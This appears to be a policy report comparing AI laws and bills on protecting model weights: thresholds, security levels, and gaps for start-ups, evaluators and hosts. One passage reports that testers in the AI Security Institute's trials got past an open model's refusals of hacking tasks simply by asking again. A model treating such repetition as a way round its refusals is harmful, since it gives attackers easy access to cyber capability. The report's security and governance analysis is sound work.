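In the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
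|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The duty to protect weights starts at the middle tier and covers all "nonpublic" weights. That wording is clearer than the states' "unreleased", which might leave a developer unsure whether it covers a model that customers can use online but cannot download. A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so developers could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to promise. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

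The bottom tier would not have to guard its weights, but it would have to report any unauthorised access to them within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. This would be a big improvement on the state laws. A report costs a start-up little compared with a secure data centre, and it could give the government time to alert other holders. The penalty of up to $1 million a day would apply to every frontier developer.

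*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the June 2026 draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill lowers this to $50 million over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year, but a developer must also meet the spending test. A start-up that spent $3 billion but earned less than the revenue threshold would still not count as a large developer.

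Under the bill, officials could only raise the thresholds. They would have to consider more efficient ways of training models, but if small models became more dangerous, only Congress could lower the compute threshold to include them. The EU's power to designate individual models is more useful here, however well compute measures danger.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill is meant to displace. Some companies that now have to protect their weights might no longer have to, because the federal test for a large developer is different.

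On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on. It is unclear whether Trahan will keep the three tiers.

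### Two other proposals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given members of Congress a private draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

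The word "or" makes a large difference to well-funded start-ups. These three invented companies each have a model above 10^26 FLOP, and their finances have stayed the same for three years:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Large under the state laws? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with few customers | $10 million | $1.2 billion | No | No | Yes |
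| Growing AI company | $200 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer with an AI laboratory | $5 billion, including $100 million from AI | $200 million | Yes | No | No |

If the FRONTIER Act replaced the state laws, as its sponsors first proposed, the growing company would gain a duty to protect its weights and the retailer would lose one. The start-up would have no such duty under the Act or the state laws. Anthropic's test looks better suited to security, because high spending suggests that a developer may have something worth stealing. But because it exempts smaller spenders, it would still not cover a developer that found a cheaper way to train a similar model.

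The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the House Homeland Security Committee, has two tests for coverage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Training must have cost over $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered operator would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and be able to shut the system down.

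The ability to shut down a model is a poor substitute for guarding its weights, because a developer can switch off its own servers but not a stolen copy running elsewhere. The bill also covers only systems offered to other people, so a developer could hold a powerful unreleased model without being subject to it.

None of the three bills has a clear path into law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring notes bipartisan support for frontier AI rules but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. A Utah bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds also died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*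 (2026).

### The thresholds side by side

The status of each rule is as of 1 December 2026.

| Rule and status | Threshold for the main security duty | Who is above it | Security duty above | Security duty below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law, in force | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | None for weights |
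| California SB 53: law, in force | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan covering unreleased weights | Above 10^26 FLOP, report a theft that leads to death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act: law, effective 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315: law, effective 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Large frontier developers | Same as California, plus a yearly audit, both from 2028 | Same as California |
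| FRONTIER Act: bill, as introduced | 10^26 FLOP, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large and very large frontier developers | A plan for nonpublic weights that meets federal minimum requirements, plus a yearly audit | Above 10^26 FLOP, report any theft of weights within 72 hours |
| Trahan's revision: outline only | Unsettled until she releases the text | Unsettled | Unsettled, but stronger state laws would survive | Unsettled, but with wider incident reporting |
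| Anthropic's proposal: private draft | A very large model, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year | The largest developers | Publish safety plans and report major incidents | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill | Over $100 million in training costs and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | Operators that offer such systems to others | Be able to shut the system down and report incidents | None |

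### The start-up with a powerful model

The first hypothetical holder is the start-up from the comparison above, which has 80 employees, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and revenue of $10 million a year. If it offers the model to customers in the EU, it owes the full Article 55 duty, because its training compute is 20 times the European threshold. If it sells only in the United States, no AI statute in force requires it to protect the model's weights.

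The company is a frontier developer in all three states. It must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report a theft if somebody is hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to report any theft, but its three-year revenue of $30 million would keep it below the middle tier.

If the developer's sales reach $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, after holding the same weights for at least a year without a duty to guard them. The model would be no more dangerous than before. The change would come sooner under the FRONTIER Act, because the totals are checked every month and, once the law has been in force for a while, a new large developer has 90 days to comply.

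### The firm that fine-tunes an open model

The second holder, a firm with 15 employees, downloads an open-weight model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10^23 FLOP to make it better at finding software flaws. The EU guidelines would make the firm responsible for the modified model only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much. In the United States, the firm is not a frontier developer because the combined total is below 10^26 FLOP. None of the AI laws requires it to secure the weights.

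This is reasonable for the original weights, which are already public, but it may not be for the firm's own changes. If those changes turned an ordinary model into an excellent tool for breaking into computers, a thief would have a good reason to steal the modified version. The EU could designate that version as posing systemic risk if it counts as a general-purpose model, but the American state laws give regulators no such power.

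The American definitions are ambiguous for a larger project. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the firm adds 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is just above the threshold, although neither company used that much by itself. New York counts both the original training and later modifications when defining a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". It is therefore unclear whether the original developer's computing power counts toward the firm's total, making the firm a frontier developer, or whether this frontier model has no frontier developer. The EU guidelines would not cover the firm, because its addition is less than a third of the original 9 × 10^25.

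### The outside evaluator

The third holder is a company of ten people that tests an unreleased model for a large developer. It has not trained a model, so it falls outside the definition of a frontier developer in all three states, and the EU duty falls on the developer. Under the New York law, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish its transparency report yet.

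The risk of theft depends heavily on how the evaluator gets access to the model. If it sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers, it never has the weights, though a thief who broke into its office might steal passwords or test results, which could still be serious. If the developer sends a copy of the weights so that the evaluator can study how the model works inside, a thief could steal the same file from either organisation. A large developer has to plan for unauthorised transfers by outsiders, so it has a good reason to put security terms in the evaluator's contract, but the statute leaves those terms to the developer.

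Illinois and the FRONTIER Act go a little further for auditors. A large developer may, but does not have to, require its compliance auditors to work on its premises, limit what they copy and keep the material confidential. The FRONTIER Act would also impose confidentiality duties on the licensed organisations that assess very large developers, and on any subcontractor that does part of the work. Defence suppliers pass on their security requirements in a similar way. But neither arrangement would cover an evaluator that a developer hires informally.

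The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap in reporting. If weights are stolen from an evaluator, the bill gives the developer 72 hours to report the theft after learning of it. Because this duty falls on the developer, an evaluator that fears the consequences could stay silent unless its contract required it to disclose the theft. A single sentence in the contract could add that requirement.

### The cloud host

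The fourth holder stores model weights for a dozen AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a company that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer. The holder could therefore store more frontier weights than any of its customers and still have no duties under the RAISE Act. The EU duty covers a model's physical infrastructure, but the developer has to meet it, mainly by choosing a secure host and agreeing suitable contract terms.

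This works well if every customer is a large developer with a competent security team. A start-up that rents the cheapest storage it can find may ask few questions, and American law gives it no reason to ask more. Several customers could also rely on the same weak system without knowing about each other, and one break-in could expose all their models. A host can therefore judge the combined danger more easily than its customers can, but none of the three state laws requires it to find out what it is storing.

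### What general law already asks

Laws written for other purposes fill some of these gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who handles personal data, including small firms, to protect it in proportion to the risk. They must normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. A host or evaluator that handles the data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay.

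Whether data protection law requires a holder to secure model weights depends on what the model was trained on. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so its weights may count as personal data. The start-up should probably assume that its weights do, because its model was trained on much of the internet. A model trained only on protein sequences could be far more dangerous to the public, but if it contains no personal data, its holder has no duty under data protection law to secure it.

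Trade secret law applies more widely but requires less. It lets an owner sue someone who steals valuable confidential information, if the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. This gives the start-up a reason to guard its weights and to demand confidentiality from its evaluator and host. The fine-tuning firm can protect its own changes this way, but not the public model it modified. No official will check these precautions, and a careless owner loses only the right to sue. As with the bottling plant and its gauge, the holder may have much less to lose than the people a theft could harm.

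The EU's NIS2 Directive comes closest to a general security duty. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include cloud services and data centres. The national laws that implement it require these organisations to manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to give the authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer that sells access to its model online might count as a cloud service.

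NIS2 therefore gives many European cloud hosts a firmer security duty than the AI laws do. Their measures must suit the risks, but they do not have to find out whether a customer's files contain a frontier model. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees unless their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A host with 30 employees and €6 million in turnover would normally be exempt, even if it stored weights for a dozen developers. If those weights contained no personal data, the host would owe only any security its customer contracts required.

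## How much dangerous AI capability lies below the thresholds, and can security duties reach it?

The gaps in these laws matter only if dangerous models fall into them. Some probably do, because training compute is a loose guide to what a model can do, and models below a fixed threshold become more capable as training methods improve. But anyone can already download many of the strongest models below the thresholds, and security duties cannot protect those.

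### Why training compute is a loose measure

Compute thresholds rely on scaling laws. When a developer trains larger models on more data by the same method, performance improves fairly predictably. Compute is therefore a good way to compare models built in similar ways. It is less reliable for comparing models from different developers or years, because better data, better algorithms and further training after the main run can all improve a model with little extra compute.

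Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made this argument early. Cohere develops AI models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but its examples were real. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights).

More recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute and combines many test results into a single capability score:

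| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

By these estimates, Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below the American one of 10^26. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, would also be below the American threshold. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but the Grok 4 estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the model to fall below the European threshold.

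A model can be mediocre at most tasks and very good at designing proteins, so a general capability score is not a measure of danger either. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, allowed for this. Cohere notes that it set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on biological sequences. Later state laws cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model can fall outside them however much compute was used to train it.

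### Four routes to a strong model below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four ways in which a developer can get a stronger model without the training compute it would normally need:

- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains an existing model further. The general improvement becomes noticeable, at about 2%, once the extra training reaches roughly 14% of the original compute.
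- **Reuse.** A new model learns from an older one, which can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times.
- **Expansion.** The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, and saves 20% to 76%.
- **More work per answer.** The model uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual when it runs, which can make up for about 100 times less in training.

Pistillo and Villalobos caution that these estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use all four methods, chiefly cost, so a strong model below a threshold is not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law. Still, a tenfold saving from reuse equals the gap between the American and European thresholds.

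The fourth route differs from the others because the user pays for it again with every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent to produce, the extra work raises the price to between $1 and $10. A fraudster who wants a million messages would have to spend at least $1 million, but someone looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might willingly pay $10. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them counts the compute a model uses when it runs. He still considers thresholds useful as a first filter.

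### How efficiency gains loosen a fixed threshold

Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after ln 10 / ln g years. That is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6.

Nobody knows how fast the resources needed for a given level of AI performance are falling, and the published figures measure different things. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

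Neither figure measures how fast training compute changes. A small model can take as much compute to train as a larger one if the developer uses more data, and data per parameter in open-weight models has roughly tripled each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The rates of 3 and 6 times a year are therefore working assumptions. Even at 10 times a year, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 would take a year.

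The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024. By December 2026, about two and a half years later, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year compounds to about 16 times, and a gain of 6 times a year to about 88 times. A developer who stays just below the threshold today could therefore match a model that would have taken between 1.6 × 10^26 and 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in June 2024.

Whether the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient depends on the danger. Help with making a pathogen would be about as harmful in 2028 as in 2026 unless vaccines or other defences improved, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall. For hacking, a model is most dangerous when it can find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. If defenders have much stronger models by 2028, today's best models may do little harm, which would strengthen the case for letting the threshold rise with the leading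 models.

### Cheap crimes with small models

A lower threshold would not catch every harmful use of AI, because some uses need very little compute. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated the compute needed to run four kinds of campaign with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based their scale on real cases:

- deceptive emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the firm Ubiquiti over $46 million
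- about 65,000 political posts over two weeks, like those a network of fake accounts published around the Brexit vote
- telephone fraud in a cloned voice, with replies generated in real time
- about 100,000 fake nude images, of the sort that criminals use for extortion.

Puri measured how much computation a text, image or piece of audio took on one Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and scaled up the results. He then widened the estimates tenfold in each direction to allow for tasks and savings he had missed. Even at the upper estimate, ten V100s would be enough for any of the campaigns, and he estimated that they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

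The study measures the cost of running models, while the AI laws use training compute. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully. But the models he considered are all below the European threshold, and most of the crimes are already common.

He then asked whether regulators could lower the limits on computing power, and compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI. He concluded that all five needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the crimes would also stop much legitimate work.

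That conclusion looks too strong. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need about 7 × 10^16 FLOP to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each. The ordinary uses in the study compare with this as follows:

| Ordinary use | Puri's estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the 65,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
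| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 | Far less |
| Filtering a day of email for 1,000 staff | 10^14 to 10^15 | Far less |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 | About the same |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 | More |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 10^18 to 10^19 | More |

The claim holds for two of the five uses and fails for at least two. Even so, a compute limit that stopped the posts would have to be more than 100 million times lower than the European training threshold, and it would interrupt a modest biology experiment.

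A security duty would not help with these crimes either. The criminals can download suitable models, so they have no need to steal one.

### How far public models trail the leaders

The value of guarding a model depends on how soon someone will publish an equally good one. If a public equivalent is six months away, a thief gains at most a six-month head start. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have estimated how long public models take to catch up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave a range based on outside data, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used AISI's own hacking tests.

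| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In its July tests, AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations and the simulated networks had no defenders.

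It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a longer lag for hacking, 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025, which suggests that public models are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. Each estimate depends on a few leading models, so one unusually good release can change it by months.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading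 American models by a wide margin.

The gap also depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores come from the developer's announcement, which is not independent evidence, but the pattern is plausible because exploiting a flaw usually takes more steps than finding it.

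These figures do not establish how much hacking ability lies below the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's May table gives no training compute for GLM-5 or its successor GLM-5.1, so either could be above or below the European threshold. The clearest evidence is still Kimi K2.5, which came close to the general ability of the best mid-2025 models with little more than half the compute that triggers the European rules.

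### What a security duty can still protect

Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot get them back. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options if it releases the weights. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards. In AISI's tests, one model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past most refusals by asking again.

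A security duty for small holders therefore matters in three situations: before a model is released, when a host or contractor has a copy of private weights, and when a customer has access to a restricted model.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments. By 16 October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model. After the announcement, the weights were probably unreleased, and so worth stealing, for about two months at most.

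Security can still be worthwhile over such a short period, because good security is more likely to prevent theft entirely when the period is short. In the earlier example of 21 holders of the same file, the licensed standard left a 65% chance of at least one theft over five years. Over six months, the chance is about 10% if every holder meets that standard, compared with 40% if the smaller holders keep their 5% yearly risk. If the file will be public after six months anyway, a duty needs to do little more than protect it until then. However, preventing each theft brings less benefit, because the thief loses only a head start.

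The head start can still be valuable. Software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. A thief who had the model in August could have used it while fewer defenders were prepared.

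GLM-5.3 also points to a problem with thresholds for modified models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Anyone can download that base, so a smaller firm that made a similar improvement with little compute would be in the same position as the fine-tuning firm described earlier.

### An attack on a host

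A security duty could also help if it covered hosts and contractors. Hugging Face, a host, runs the main public library of AI models, with more than two million of them by 2025, according to Gomes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions that the company had to defend itself in 2026 during a breach that came from OpenAI.

The breach at Hugging Face shows how a failure at one company can cause problems for another, though a breach at a host does not always lead to stolen weights. A duty on OpenAI might have addressed the cause, and requiring Hugging Face to detect intruders might have limited the effects.

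Most of the models that Hugging Face hosts are public, but a company in its position may also store customers' private files. An intruder could steal those files whether or not the customers were above a compute threshold.

One incident cannot show how often hosts, evaluators or vendors lose models. More public reports would still be a poor guide to the rate, because the American state laws require stolen weights to be reported only after someone has been hurt.

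### Access without the weights

The third situation is that of Z.ai's security partners. A small security firm with an account on a restricted model does not have the weights, but anyone who steals its password can use the model until somebody notices. The developer can then close the account, which makes this kind of theft much less serious than losing the weights. Protecting logins, removing former employees' access and reporting a loss quickly are also cheap precautions. A security duty would burden a small firm less here than in the other two situations.

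American security duties would do little to protect weights held abroad. Most of the strong models in Epoch AI's table with training compute estimates below 10^25 FLOP come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. An American duty on small developers could cover American hosts that store private copies of these models, but not the developers' own computers in China.

### Would a duty make developers publish their weights?

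A developer can escape a duty to guard unreleased weights by releasing them. Critics of security rules for small firms therefore worry that the rules would lead more developers to publish the weights of dangerous models.

Suppose a start-up would make $10 million a year by keeping its model private and selling access, or $7 million by publishing the weights and charging for support. If a security duty cost it $2 million, it would still make more by keeping the model private, but if the duty cost $4 million, it would make more by publishing. As with the French firms that stayed at 49 employees, the start-ups most likely to switch are those that would have made almost as much by publishing anyway.

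Large developers have not responded this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept the weights of their leading models private in the first half of 2026, when European and Californian security duties were already in force. They had far more revenue to lose than a start-up, so their behaviour is weak evidence about small firms.

Developers also publish weights for reasons that have little to do with security costs. Open models attract users and outside improvements, and Chinese companies were releasing strong ones well before the American state laws took effect. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 at first, which suggests that a company committed to open release may still hold back a model because of what it can do.

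A rule that covers only closed models would give developers a stronger reason to release their models' weights. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models did not appear to cover open ones. If governments made that review compulsory but kept the same scope, a developer could avoid it by releasing the weights. Testing dangerous models before release, whether open or closed, would remove that advantage.

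People also disagree about how bad open release would be. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different targets, because a technology company can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may wait months for its suppliers to do so.

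### Would they move abroad?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that restrictions move risk elsewhere. He expects that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers not subject to Western rules. Officials would then see less of how AI is being used, and the danger might not fall by much.

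His evidence includes the rapid growth of public model libraries and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

This is good evidence that people look for ways around a ban on something useful. It is much weaker evidence against security duties, which require a holder to protect a model but let its customers keep using it. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot is avoiding a limit on their own work, whereas a developer that must secure its weights has to pay for the security and will compare that cost with the cost of moving.

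For developers that train large models, moving could be expensive. Gomes cites a study that found only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and China about 15%. A company leaving both would have to compete for the remaining tenth. A firm that only fine-tunes or runs a small model could move far more easily, because it needs much less hardware.

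Customers can switch suppliers even if no company relocates. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the American government limited access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and argues that such limits make open models more attractive. The timing shows that customers had an alternative, but not how many switched to it. GLM-5.2 could also cost as little as a quarter of the price of leading American models, which would have attracted customers even without the limits.

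American companies' caution may also have less effect if foreign companies do not wait. Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with hacking abilities while some American ones slowed their releases. That weakens the case for delaying a model, because a rival may publish something similar. But it is a poor reason to leave an American model unguarded in the meantime, since a thief would still get the stronger version months early.

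A duty to protect weights could plausibly drive small developers to publish their weights or leave, but nobody can reliably estimate that risk yet. Direct evidence would come from comparing what developers do before and after such a duty applies to them. Researchers can't yet make that comparison because California's law is new and affects few companies, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

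## What could security duties for smaller AI holders look like?

A duty to protect model weights is hard to enforce unless someone specifies which kinds of thieves the protection must stop. Most attempts to do this for AI use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. It defines each security level (SL) by the attacker a system should be able to stop.

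| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and the holder's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access |
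| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. A regulator would therefore have more expert agreement to support a baseline duty than a top-tier one.

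RAND lists extra, less secure copies of a model's weights among the ways thieves can get them. A developer that has spent heavily to reach SL4 gains little if an evaluator stores the same weights at SL1.

RAND says that each level takes significantly more money and effort than the last. SL1 is cheap because a firm gets many of the protections by using a modern cloud provider. SL3 includes the federal standard that CMMC Level 2 suppliers must meet, so a machine shop with five staff may already have to meet much of SL3. The rest of SL3 is harder for a small firm. It includes an elite outside team that tries to break in, an insider-threat programme, and security staff who have dealt with advanced, persistent hackers. At SL4 and above, the measures also slow everyone's work.

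In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Two years later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4, though this was one writer's assessment and not an audit.

Anthropic reports some of its progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, but had not focused on physical security to match. It aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027.

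*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from an industry task force that aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The holder would need buildings modelled on those that intelligence agencies use, and AI chips with protections that current chips lack. The task force is still unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

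If the largest developers cannot yet reach SL5, requiring it of an evaluator with ten staff would effectively ban the evaluator from holding the weights. A ban might be right for a few models, but the regulator should then state it openly and offer the evaluator another way to work.

### How RAND would make developers comply

The security levels are voluntary guidance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reviews seven American security programmes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites. It then sketches three ways to enforce AI security and a fourth that relies on cooperation.

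| Approach | Who would be covered | Main penalty | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and suspension of work | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of the authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
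| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that want the help | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Only the first approach, which Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI, would cover a small developer that did not want to take part. It divides developers into tiers by training compute. Developers above 10^26 FLOP would have to defend against nation states, and government hackers would test their defences. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have to meet a baseline and be audited yearly. Those below 10^23 would have to register their models, meet the baseline and certify their own compliance.

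Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline for the lowest tier could roughly match SL3. That would be a lot to ask of a student who had trained a small model, and it fits poorly with their principle that duties should suit a firm's risk and capacity. They also report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees already find defence security rules a serious barrier. A baseline nearer SL1 would suit the lowest tier better.

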